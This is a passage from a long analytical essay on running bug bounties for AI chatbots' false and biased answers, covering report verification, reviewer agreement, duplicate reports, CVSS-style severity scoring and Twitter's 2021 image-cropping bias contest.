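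Someone with a medical licence may not have checked a particular report. Requiring credentials would also exclude a patient who has spent years reading about one rare disease, or an amateur historian who knows a town's archives better than most professors. It would be fairer to let anyone submit a first report if it includes a sample of the model's answers and a source for the correct ones. Preparing these takes time, which discourages careless submissions, and requires people to check their reports.

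Reviewers may also treat an unknown reporter less favourably. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes, and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to do better in borderline cases. Reputation may partly reflect qualities that their comparison left out, such as how well people answer follow-up questions. Hiding the reporter's name until the first decision would take little effort and would protect newcomers if reviewers are biased.

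### Checking whether an answer is false

A security reviewer can run a demonstration and see whether the attack works. For a report of a factual error, the reviewer must confirm both that the chatbot gives the reported answer and that the answer is wrong. People with different skills can do these two checks, and the one that takes less effort should come first.

Software can reject a report that lacks the prompts, the answers, the model version or a source. A reviewer with no special knowledge can then run new prompts to see whether the model still gives the disputed answer. Only reports that pass both checks need to go to a specialist. Suppose 100 reports arrive, of which 15 are valid, and a specialist charges $100 to assess each one. Sending them all to the specialist costs $10,000, or $667 per valid report. If the earlier checks cost $10 a report and remove 60 invalid reports and one valid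 one, the total falls to $4,900, or $350 for each of the 14 valid reports that remain.

Requiring a source makes the specialist's job easier. If a report quotes the relevant sentence from a drug's official label, with its date, the specialist can check whether that passage contradicts the AI's answer instead of having to work out whether the claim is true. The reviewer should still look for a second source, because reporters choose sources that support them. AI-written reports may also cite papers that do not exist, which are easier to discover than real papers that do not support the claim. In Chang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT cited three real but irrelevant papers to clinicians, and a reviewer who only searched for the titles would not catch the problem.

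Some false answers have no source that directly contradicts them. If a model wrongly says that Nevada has an AI Sanitation Bill, for example, the reporter has to show that a search of the state's official list of bills finds nothing. The reviewer then needs to know whether the list is complete and whether the bill might have another name.

For difficult reports, the reviewer needs to know as much as the reporter. A general practitioner may not realise that a second heart trace can change a diagnosis, and would reject a cardiologist's correct report as a quibble. But a bounty that covers medicine, law and history in 20 languages would need reviewers for 60 combinations of subject and language, and most of them would have nothing to do in an average week. A developer could keep a list of specialists and pay them by the hour instead of employing them. In a small field, the best reviewers may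 also be the people most likely to submit reports, so they should not judge reports from colleagues or rivals. Their fee should be the same whether they accept or reject a report.

Even specialists make mistakes, and asking two of them independently shows how often they disagree. The raw percentage can flatter them. If two reviewers each accept 20 per cent of reports at random, they will agree 68 per cent of the time, because both accept 4 per cent and both reject 64 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

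κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such reviewers who agree on 80 per cent of reports have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A low kappa suggests that the rules are unclear or that the reviewers do not know enough about the subject. The developer should check for these problems on a trial batch before it starts rejecting reports.

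When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide, as happened in the ChatGPT study. If each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time and they make mistakes independently, the final decision is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the third reviewer is needed for only 32 per cent of reports. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because three doctors who learned the same outdated rule at medical school will all reject a report that corrects it.

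An appeal gives the reporter a chance to point this out. A new reviewer should hear it without knowing who made the first decision, and the reporter should have to add evidence or identify a specific mistake, or too many people will appeal. Security reporters can also appeal outside the organisation that rejected their report. If curl refuses to assign a public catalogue number to a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal within the CVE programme and another body can assign one. Stenberg gives this as one reason curl cannot simply dismiss minor reports. No comparable body can rule that a chatbot is wrong about kidney disease, so a developer that wants specialists to trust its decisions would have to let someone outside the company hear appeals.

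### How reliable AI reviewers are

AI reviewers could make checking reports much cheaper, but in 2025 they were poor at rejecting invalid ones. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify published HackerOne reports as valid or invalid. It recognised 91 per cent of the valid reports but only 28 per cent of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82 per cent, lower than the 86 per cent it would have achieved by accepting every report, because most of the reports were valid. Another model, DeepSeek, recognised 44 per cent of the invalid reports but wrongly rejected more of the valid ones.

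In a queue like curl's, with 16 valid reports in every 100, a reviewer with GPT-5's error rates would reject about 25 reports, one or two of them valid. People would still have to check the other 75, about 60 of them invalid. The test may understate what a well-equipped system could do, because the models saw only the text, could not run code, and sometimes did not know which products the bounty covered. The models did better on the one type of fault tested when Zheng and colleagues gave them a list of common reasons for rejection.

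AI systems do better when they can look things up. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) describes an AI checker that splits long answers into separate claims and searches Google for evidence on each. It agreed with human annotators on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 76. Many of the claims came from short biographies, and the annotators were not specialists, so this is better evidence about checking dates and birthplaces than about checking medical claims.

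Detailed instructions help AI judges assess answers to medical questions. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test published in 2025, uses an AI judge to decide whether a chatbot's answers meet criteria that doctors wrote in advance. OpenAI found that the judge agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But a bounty is meant to find errors that nobody anticipated, so doctors won't have written criteria for them.

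Models have improved a great deal since these tests, but Stenberg's experience in October 2026 suggests that they still judge importance poorly. The AI-written reports curl receives usually describe a real problem and often demonstrate it well, but the models are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Stenberg adds that people are bad at this too.

Instead of relying on published tests, a developer can give an AI reviewer several hundred old reports that specialists have already judged, and measure separately how many of the valid and invalid ones it judges correctly. If the AI is good at recognising valid reports but bad at catching invalid ones, the developer can use it to fast-track reports but should not let it decide payments. The developer should also send a random sample of the AI's rejections to specialists, because otherwise nobody will notice when it rejects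 valid reports.

### Letting a test decide

A developer can avoid most of these judgements for one kind of bias. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed a method for models that make predictions with a known right answer. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans, and it is wrong for 10 per cent of all borrowers but 20 per cent of the self-employed.

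1. The reporter submits two pieces of software. One identifies the group, in this case self-employed borrowers. The other is a model that makes better predictions for that group.
2. The bank runs both on held-out data, which are past cases that the reporter has not seen. It measures what share of borrowers belong to the group and how much the new model reduces the error rate among them.
3. If the improvement is large enough, the bank accepts the report and pays.
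4. The bank updates its model by adding a rule: if the borrower is self-employed, use the reporter's model, and otherwise use the old one.

The reporter has shown that better predictions were possible for the group, and the model is immediately updated to make them, so nobody has to argue about whether the group deserves attention or whether the difference is unfair. A second person who submits the same finding earns nothing, because the updated model already includes the improvement.

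The number of updates is limited. Let μ be the group's share of all cases and Δ the fall in its error rate. Predictions for everyone else stay the same, so the overall error rate falls by μ × Δ. If the self-employed are 5 per cent of borrowers and the new model cuts their error rate from 20 to 12 per cent, the overall rate falls by 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

Suppose the bank accepts only reports that reduce the overall error rate by at least ε. After T updates, a model that started with error rate E₀ has an error rate of at most E₀ − Tε. An error rate cannot be negative, so

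T ≤ E₀ / ε

If the starting error rate is 10 per cent and each update must reduce it by at least ε = 0.4 percentage points, the bank will make at most 25 updates. Held-out data give only an estimate of the improvement. If that estimate is always within ε/4 of the truth and the bank accepts only estimates of at least 3ε/4, every accepted report brings a true improvement of at least ε/2, so the limit doubles to 50. The bank can therefore calculate its maximum payout in advance.

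Held-out data can become less reliable for checking reports as they are reused. Reporters learn something about the data from each decision, and someone who submits enough small variations may find one that passes by luck. The bank can limit this by revealing only whether it accepted a report and by using more held-out cases if it expects more submissions. Groups can also overlap, so a later rule for young borrowers might make predictions worse for self-employed borrowers. Globus-Harris and colleagues deal with this by going back to an earlier version of the model for the affected group. Each such repair also lowers the overall error rate, so the number of repairs is limited too.

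The method reduces errors measured against the recorded data, which does not always reduce bias. If Amazon had tested its recruiting tool against its own past hiring decisions, a model that copied their preference for men more closely would have counted as an improvement. Loan repayments are a better measure, although a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

This method does not suit open-ended text because a question can have many good answers and many kinds of bad ones, so software cannot simply count the errors. A developer can hold back questions with known answers, but there is no agreed list of everything people might ask, so it cannot easily work out what share of use a group of questions represents. The method also requires the reporter to supply a better model. A statistician can build a loan model that is more accurate for one group on a laptop,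 but a pharmacist who finds a chatbot's mistakes about drug interactions cannot be expected to build a better chatbot.

A narrow version might still work. The pharmacist could define the group as "questions about whether two named drugs interact" and propose that the chatbot consult a particular database before answering them. The developer could then compare the chatbot's answers with and without this change on several hundred held-out pairs of drugs. This would suit questions with short, checkable answers, but someone would still have to read the rest of each reply. A chatbot can correctly state that two drugs interact and then give dangerous advice about what to do.

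## Handling duplicate reports

A correct, well-documented report usually earns nothing if someone else sent it first. This suits the developer, which pays only once for each fault. But several people may spend weeks on the same fault for a single reward, as Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues note in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2021). The bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated duplicates fifth among 16 problems. Reviewers seem to mind duplicates less. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) found that they were the second least often listed challenge.

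The rule also encourages people to rush. O'Hare and Shepherd (2020), in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, blame the race to be first for reports that lack essential details. While the developer asks for those details, someone else may send a fuller report, which then counts as the duplicate. One maintainer in the open-source study thought this was unfair to the person with the better report.

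Rushing would do more damage in a bounty for factual failures, because people can take a screenshot in a minute, while collecting a sample of 200 answers may take a day or more. A developer could let people reserve their place by describing the category they are testing, then give them a week to collect the evidence. It would have to limit each person to one or two reservations to stop anyone from reserving every category in a field such as pharmacology.

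### How common duplicates are

Cuevas and colleagues put duplicates at 30 to 40 per cent of submissions, in a passage that cites a 2016 workshop paper by Zhao and others. The figure probably comes from Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015), which gave 39.5 per cent for public programmes and 32.1 per cent for invitation-only ones. The totals in eWeek's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* (2016) give a duplicate rate of 36 per cent. People still quote the 30 to 40 per cent figure for bounties in general, but it seems to describe one platform about a decade ago.

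The share of reports marked as duplicates also understates the risk to someone who has found a real fault, because the total includes invalid reports. On Bugcrowd's public programmes, 18 per cent of submissions were valid and new. If the 39.5 per cent marked as duplicates also concerned real faults, someone reporting a real fault had a 69 per cent chance of being too late (39.5 / 57.5), compared with 47 per cent on invitation-only programmes.

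Duplicates rose sharply when more people joined during the pandemic. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced "Bug Bounty Platform"* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compared Bugcrowd's records for March to May 2020 with the same months of other years. There were 72 per cent more active reporters than in 2019, probably because people who had lost their jobs or were on leave had time to search. Valid reports rose from 9,525 to 25,864, but the share that earned money fell from 36 to 16 per cent. These figures imply about 16,000 more valid reports but only about 700 more paid ones.

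The average payment per valid report fell by two thirds, to $122. On public programmes, where most newcomers had to start, only 7 per cent of valid reports earned money. Not all the unpaid reports were duplicates, since some went to programmes that never pay, but Zrahia and colleagues found much the same pattern when they excluded those programmes.

Returns also fall for people who stay with one programme. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. A person's chance of reaching a *k*th find in the same programme fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while the total reward from *k* finds rose in proportion to k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives

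expected payoff ∝ k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45

By this formula, the expected payoff at the tenth find is about 35 per cent of that at the first. For people who spread their finds over many programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly (k^0.19), so switching programmes makes sense. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' statistical model, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing programme. The data do not show how much of this comes from duplicates and how much from the remaining faults being harder to find.

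Maillart and colleagues also found that programmes with twice as many reporters had slightly more than twice as many rewarded bugs, which seems to contradict the experience of 2020. But the popular programmes in their comparison may have had more software to search, whereas in 2020 people joined much faster than new programmes opened.

A new version of a chatbot would probably attract people as a new programme would. A developer can also renew interest by opening the bounty in stages, an approach O'Hare and Shepherd mention. It might open medicine in March and law in April, though each opening would start another race.

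### What the risk costs a specialist

Suppose a pharmacist needs $1,000 worth of time to document a flaw, has a 50 per cent chance of convincing the reviewers, and would receive $5,000. If *d* is the chance that someone else has already reported a valid flaw,

expected return = 0.5 × (1 − d) × $5,000 − $1,000

The table applies duplicate rates from Bugcrowd to these invented amounts. The last row treats every unpaid valid report in spring 2020 as a duplicate, so it is a worst case.

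| Chance that a valid report is a duplicate | Expected return | Bounty needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$1,500 | $2,000 |
| 47% (invitation-only, 2015) | +$325 | $3,770 |
| 69% (public, 2015) | −$225 | $6,450 |
| 84% (all programmes, spring 2020) | −$600 | $12,500 |

A pharmacist who reports once a year cannot make up for a duplicate with the next find, as a full-time bug hunter can. Bugcrowd still gives later finders points, which improve their chances of an invitation to a private programme. Those points are useful to a hacker but worth almost nothing to a pharmacist.

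Bugcrowd has encouraged customers to start with private, invitation-only programmes, partly because of duplicates, and 97 per cent of its new programmes were private by 2020. A developer who invites pharmacists to test a chatbot could go further and assign each one a different chapter of a reference book. This would produce few duplicates, but nobody else would notice what a pharmacist had missed in their chapter.

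### When two false answers are the same failure

Google treats bugs as duplicates if they come from the same underlying problem, according to Wang and colleagues. *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions*, a guide from the bounty platform Intigriti, classes a later report as a duplicate if the fix for the earlier one would also have resolved it. Both approaches work best when engineers can locate the fault, which they often cannot do when a model gives a false answer.

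Suppose a bounty pays $600 for each new failure, and five pharmacists, one after another, report AI answers about drug interactions. All five answers are wrong in some way, because ibuprofen and naproxen can raise lithium to dangerous levels, and grapefruit juice can do the same with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug.

| Reporter | Question to the chatbot | What is wrong with the answer | Likely repair |
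|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Can I take ibuprofen with lithium? | Says it is safe | Look up interactions in a database |
| Beth | I'm on lithium. Is ibuprofen OK for a headache? | Says it is safe | Look up interactions in a database |
| Carlos | Can I take naproxen with lithium? | Says it is safe | Look up interactions in a database |
| Dina | Can I drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin? | Says it is safe | Look up interactions in a database |
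| Emma | Can I take ibuprofen with lithium? | Correctly advises against it, but cites an invented study | Check that cited studies exist |

Who gets paid depends on how the developer groups the reports. Ahmed and Emma typed the same question but found different faults. Ahmed and Dina asked about different drugs, but one repair might fix both answers.

| Group by | Who is paid | Total | How to turn one finding into several |
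|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ahmed, Beth, Carlos, Dina | $2,400 | Rephrase the question |
| False claim | Ahmed, Carlos, Dina, Emma | $2,400 | Report each pair of drugs separately |
| Topic | Ahmed, Dina | $1,200 | Define narrower topics |
| Repair | Ahmed, Emma | $1,200 | Difficult, unless the reporter can predict the repair |

Grouping by wording is the worst of these methods. Beth gets paid for repeating Ahmed's finding, while Emma gets nothing for finding something new. Anyone with a chatbot could also produce a hundred versions of Ahmed's question in a minute and submit each as a new report.

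Grouping reports by false claim is easy to do on the day a report arrives, but one person could then send a separate report about each of the many drugs that interact with lithium. Grouping by topic prevents this but has a serious drawback, because once someone has reported one error about lithium, nobody has a financial reason to look for a worse one.

Grouping by repair best reflects what a report is worth to the developer, but the developer may not know the repair for months. The developer also chooses the repair, and that choice determines which reports count as duplicates. If engineers add a database lookup, four of the reports count as one. If they wait for the next model and hope it makes fewer mistakes, every factual error counts as a duplicate of the first one reported.

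Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* offers a principle that protects reporters from this: the developer should pay for any eligible finding that leads it to make a change. If the new database covered medicines but not food, Dina's report would lead to another change, and she would still earn her $600.

Systematic flaws can overlap without being identical. One person may report errors about combining lithium with other drugs, and another may report errors about combining painkillers with psychiatric drugs. Both categories include ibuprofen with lithium. The reviewer can remove the shared questions from the later report and test the rest. If the failure rate is still higher than the developer claims, the later report covers a new flaw. This test seems the fairest basis for payment, and grouping reports by false claim is a quick way to sort them when they arrive.

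### Paying more than the first reporter

If the developer treats the four interaction reports as one group and Carlos has by far the best evidence, the developer could divide the money in several ways.

| Rule | Ahmed | Beth | Carlos | Dina | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | $600 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Shared equally | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 | $600 |
| Declining by half | $600 | $300 | $150 | $75 | $1,125 |
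| Pooled, with equal shares for each new false claim | $200 | $0 | $200 | $200 | $600 |
| First, plus $300 for the best evidence | $600 | $0 | $300 | $0 | $900 |

Equal sharing keeps the cost fixed but rewards people for opening extra accounts. If Ahmed sent his report twice more under other names, there would be six shares of $100 and he would collect $300 instead of $150. The developer also has to wait for late reports before it can pay anyone.

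Smaller payments for duplicates make coming second less disappointing, and halving the payment with each report caps the total at $1,200. But Ahmed could give his report to a friend, who would submit it and collect $300. Identity checks would not stop this, because the friend is a real person.

If a pool pays only for new claims, Beth earns nothing for repeating Ahmed's finding, while Carlos and Dina earn money for extending it. Reporters also have much less reason to split a finding into several reports, since ten reports about ten lithium interactions share the same $600. But each new claim reduces the other shares, so people will argue about what counts as new.

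The bonus for evidence deals most directly with hurried reports. Reporters don't know whether they are first when they submit, so they all have some reason to collect a proper sample. Late reports can also save the developer work by confirming the fault. O'Hare and Shepherd propose paying vetted hackers to reproduce other people's findings, but warn that such a checker could reject a report and later submit the same fault as their own. A late reporter who found the fault independently has already reproduced and submitted it, so they can't do this. For a bounty on false answers, paying the first reporter and adding a bonus for the best evidence looks like the best of these rules, provided the group is not too broad.

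Maillart and colleagues describe a different idea, from a researcher named Ozment, in which the reward rises until somebody claims it. If it starts at $200 and rises by $50 a week, a person who already knows of a fault gains on average by waiting another week if

(1 − h) × $250 > $200

where *h* is the chance that someone else reports it during that week. Waiting therefore pays if *h* is below 20 per cent. The rising reward attracts people to errors that are hard to find, but the people least worried about rivals wait longest, and those are the specialists who know of errors that nobody else would notice. Users would meanwhile go on receiving the wrong dose.

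### Lists of known issues

When a developer rejects a report by saying it already knew about the failure, the reporter can't check the claim, and the developer has a reason to make it even if it's false, because it avoids a $600 payment. Publishing a list of known issues before the bounty opens settles most of these disputes and keeps people from documenting failures that won't earn a reward.

The list has to be specific. An entry such as "may make mistakes about medicines" would turn all five pharmacists' reports into duplicates. A better entry would give the model version, the date, the kind of question and the failure rate, for example "wrong on 6 per cent of 500 questions about pairs of drugs". A reporter who showed a failure rate of 15 per cent for drugs that older patients often take would then have found something the list did not disclose.

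Entries should also expire. Otherwise a developer could list a flaw, leave it alone for years and never pay anyone who showed that it was getting worse. Bugcrowd's principle would also support paying for a report that finally persuades the developer to act, because that report has led to a change.

The main objection to publishing a precise list is that it gives critics the questions they need to produce embarrassing screenshots. A developer that keeps its list private can still prove what it knew by publishing a dated cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a string of characters computed from the entry's text that doesn't reveal the text. In a dispute, the developer would show the reporter the entry, and the reporter could check that it matched the fingerprint. A match proves that the entry existed by that date, but keeping the list private means that reporters may still work on failures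 the developer already knows about.

### What duplicates can tell a developer

If 30 people independently report that a chatbot approves taking ibuprofen with lithium, many other users have probably seen the same answer. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) similarly argues that, in security, counting reports or rating how serious the faults are ignores how likely other people are to discover them. An error's severity also depends on how many people it reaches.

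Security researchers have used duplicates to measure this likelihood. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, counts a duplicate as an independent rediscovery if a different person reported it. An earlier analysis of more than 2,600 flaws, *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), found a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. These rates are far below Bugcrowd's share of duplicates, perhaps because browser flaws are harder to find. The measures may also differ, since a flaw that 20 people report is one rediscovered flaw but 19 duplicate reports.

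More than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. Some of the people who reported them may have been following the same news or using the same tools. A maintainer in the open-source study likewise described duplicates arriving in waves. If 50 people run the same AI tester on a chatbot and send in identical reports, those reports count as roughly one discovery and are weak evidence of what patients ask. A developer can check how often patients ask similar questions by counting them in its own usage records.

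Paying only the first reporter discourages others from sending duplicate reports, and a public list of known issues discourages them further. An "I saw this too" button, with no payment attached, would recover some of the lost information.

Duplicates can also help to estimate how many errors nobody has found. Suppose two teams of pharmacists test the same chatbot without seeing each other's results. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 50, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 40 errors. If it also found half of all the errors, its 50 finds imply a total of 100:

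N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the overlap. Together the teams found 70 different errors (40 + 50 − 20), so about 30 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate of the total anywhere from about 75 to 120.

The estimate is too low when some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose the chatbot actually makes 200 errors, of which 50 are easy to find and 150 are hard. Each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding each easy error and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one.

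| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that exist | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Each team finds, on average | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Both teams find, on average | 18 | 1.5 | 19.5 |

The formula gives 45 × 45 / 19.5, or about 104, roughly half the true number. Both teams keep finding the same easy errors, so the overlap makes their search look more thorough than it is. The developer would expect about 33 more errors when about 130 remained, nearly all of them hard to find. The developer should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum.

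Teams with different specialities cause the opposite mistake. If cardiologists test one half of the subject and kidney specialists test the other, they will share few findings and the formula will give far too high a total. The estimate also depends on how the developer defines a duplicate. If the developer compares the two lists by wording, almost nothing will match and the estimate will be enormous, while matching by broad topic will make it too small. The method works best on a limited set of claims, such as every interaction listed in one reference book.

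An ordinary bounty provides poor data for this estimate, because people avoid subjects they think others have already searched, and those who suspect they are too late may not report at all. The developer would do better to pay both teams a fixed fee and keep each team's results from the other until both finish. It would pay twice for the 20 errors that both teams found, but it needs that overlap to estimate how many errors they missed.

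## Rating the severity of false and biased answers

Recommending twice the safe dose of a drug is a more serious error than getting the date of a film wrong, even if a chatbot makes both errors equally often. Bounty programs have to rate severity because it affects how much reporters earn and which faults engineers fix first. In computer security, the usual starting point for this is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

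### What goes into a CVSS score

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, has 11 basic inputs. Five describe how an attack works, and six describe the damage. Reviewers rate each of three kinds of loss twice, once for the flawed system and once for any other systems the attack reaches.

| Input | Question about a security flaw | Meaning for a false answer |
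|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Can someone attack over the internet, or must they touch the device? | None, as there is no attacker |
| Attack complexity | Must the attacker get round a defence? | None |
| Attack requirements | Does the attack work only under certain conditions? | Loosely resembles the failure rate |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account or special rights? | None |
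| User interaction | Must a victim do something, such as open a file? | The user always has to ask and then believe the answer |
| Confidentiality | Does secret information leak? | Usually none |
| Integrity | Can the attacker alter information? | The information is wrong, but nobody altered it |
| Availability | Does the system stop working? | None |

The reviewer picks one of two to four options for each input, and a calculator produces the score. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, built the calculator by sorting about 15 million combinations of inputs into 270 groups. It asked experts to compare examples from different groups and used their answers to rank the groups.

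A single judgement can move a flaw from one severity band to another. The attack that revealed Google users' phone numbers worked over the internet and needed no help from the victim. Google's panel used its own method, but suppose a reviewer scored the leak with CVSS and gave every attack input its most severe value. The score would then depend on the confidentiality rating. Under the specification, the loss of limited information is rated low unless it has a direct, serious impact. The leak would score 6.9 (medium) if the reviewer considered a phone number a minor loss, but 8.7 (high) if the reviewer worried about criminals hijacking people's phone lines.

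A flaw that causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability scores 0. A strict reviewer would therefore give 0 to both the dangerous dose and the wrong film date. FIRST leaves several factors for each organisation to weigh separately, including the number of customers affected, threats to life and damage to reputation. Organisations can record a risk of injury in an optional part of the score, but only when the risk comes from a technical flaw.

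### How far security reviewers agree

People who use CVSS disagree more than the precision of its scores implies. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users of version 3.1 to rate four flaws each. One flaw let an attacker plant code on a web page that ran whenever somebody visited. The official guidance counts visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58 per cent of participants agreed, and the coefficient of agreement was 0.02, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

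They did little better on "scope", the input for whether an attack affects anything beyond the flawed component. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 has since replaced scope with the separate damage ratings for other systems.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. Sixty-eight per cent of them changed the severity band of at least one flaw, and 43 per cent of the repeat ratings differed from the originals. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked flaws and inputs that experts found difficult, so disagreement over ordinary flaws is probably lower.

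Consulting the official CVSS documents while rating made people more accurate, but experience with CVSS did not. About 30 per cent had never read the documents. One participant admitted to choosing an input arbitrarily to bring the score down to a level that seemed right. Most participants still considered CVSS useful, partly because it gives companies and their customers a common language.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, found similar inconsistency in published scores. They compared ratings in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from 266 other organisations. For 73 per cent of these organisations, the two ratings of a typical flaw differed on at least one input. Individual organisations were also inconsistent. When they grouped Microsoft's flaws by identical description, type and affected product, they found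 differing ratings within 47 per cent of the groups.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. A company that distributes software with extra protections switched on may rightly rate a flaw lower than the software's developers do. Similarly, a wrong answer about a drug's dose is less dangerous in a product that displays the official label beside it. A severity rating for a false answer should therefore name the product as well as the model.

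Bug bounty platforms' ratings differed from the US database's, particularly on damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reporters may exaggerate the damage to earn a larger reward. That is a conjecture about only four platforms, but the incentive exists. It would be stronger in a bounty where the damage is a prediction about what a reader might do.

CVSS scores are also a poor guide to how likely an attack is. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with EPSS, a system that predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw, and found agreement no better than chance (a kappa of 0.00). *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) argues that such disagreement need not mean either system is wrong, because the systems measure different aspects of risk. Reviewers should likewise rate how bad the consequences of a false answer are separately from how often those consequences are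 likely to occur.

### Twitter's attempt to score bias

Twitter had to invent its own severity scale in 2021. The events behind it began on a Friday night in September 2020, when a white PhD student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter's cropping software favoured Madland's face over a Black colleague's. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), thousands of people joined in over the weekend, many running their own tests with pictures of different people. The software had chosen which part of a picture to show in previews since January 2018. It was trained on records of where people looked first, so it learned their habits of attention.

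Twitter's researchers tested its image-cropping software for four months and confirmed that it favoured white people over Black people. They also found that it favoured women over men. Users' examples had suggested that it favoured men (Vanian, 2021, *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties*), so a collection of striking screenshots can be misleading. In May 2021 Twitter published its results and stopped cropping most pictures on phones.

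Kyra Yee, one of the researchers, thought the study was too narrow, partly because it had reduced race to Black and white. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, proposed a contest to find what the team had missed. They had about four weeks to prepare it for DEF CON. In *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, Chowdhury told Tech Brew that the scoring rubric was the hardest part. The team found a great deal of research on types of harm, but very little that broke them into separate items and gave each one a value.

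The rubric began with the type of harm. Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than psychological, reputational or economic harm. Harm from ordinary pictures also earned more than harm that somebody could cause by doctoring a picture. Judges then multiplied the points according to several criteria, as Kucenko and colleagues describe:

- how severe the damage was, and whether it involved more than one aspect of identity, such as race and age together;
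- how many users it affected;
- how likely it was, or, for doctored pictures, how easily someone could cause it;
- how well the entrant justified the method, demonstrated the harm and explained why it mattered;
- how creative the entry was.

The last two items reward the quality of the entry, which makes sense when judges have to rank contest entries. In a standing bounty they would distort the severity rating, because a badly written report doesn't make the answer it describes any less dangerous.

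Entrants had one week, from 30 July to 6 August, and had to grade their own entries with the rubric. Twitter had eight entries on the last evening and about four times as many by the next morning. Its staff then had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before four judges, from inside and outside the company, decided the results.

Bogdan Kulynych, a PhD student in Switzerland, won the $3,500 first prize. Kulynych generated 16 realistic faces and altered them until the software rated them more eye-catching. *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* (Halladay, 2022) reports that the changes tended to make the faces lighter or warmer in tone, smoother, younger, slimmer and more feminine.

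The company HALT AI won $1,000 for showing that Twitter's software cropped out elderly and disabled people. The $500 third prize went to a human rights researcher who used bilingual memes to show that the software was biased towards Latin script over Arabic, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* (2021). Twitter also gave $1,000 each to the most innovative entry, which showed a bias towards emojis with lighter skin, and the most generalisable entry.

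The judges and staff argued about the results. Some staff felt strongly about entries that had not scored well enough to win, so they added honourable mentions on the spot. The rubric evidently left out something its designers considered important, which is unsurprising because it was a first attempt and nobody had time to test it on sample entries.

### What the critics objected to

AJL praised the rubric for rewarding entrants who explained how a bias would harm people. But Sasha Costanza-Chock, AJL's research director, objected to the extra points for affecting more users. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, told Tech Brew that this would discourage people from looking for biases against trans people, who make up a small share of the population. Because the number affected was a multiplier, a severe harm to a small group lost the same proportion of its points as a mild one. The credit for harm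 across several aspects of identity only partly offset this, since it didn't help small groups harmed over a single aspect.

Tech Brew reports no reply from Twitter on this point. Counting the people harmed makes sense because a developer that can fix only one of two equally severe faults should normally fix the one that harms more users, but faults are seldom equally severe.

AJL also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores. Outsiders could not see how the multipliers had affected the ranking or how often the judges agreed, so other organisations had little evidence to help them improve the rubric. CVSS handles this better by requiring anyone who publishes a score to publish the inputs behind it as well.

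Twitter did not pay or formally credit the people whose complaints had started the process, even though Chowdhury had pointed out that companies were getting "free labor" from users who tested the software themselves. About 25 of the contest's entrants also went unpaid. A developer could pay for valid complaints that arrived before the bounty opened, at least when the complainant had supplied evidence that the developer used.

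AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated decisions, complained that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm while keeping those behind its timeline and advertising closed. Twitter chose the cropping algorithm because its code was already public. Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme but acknowledged it would need much more investment, and Twitter never held another contest.

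### Scales for harm from information

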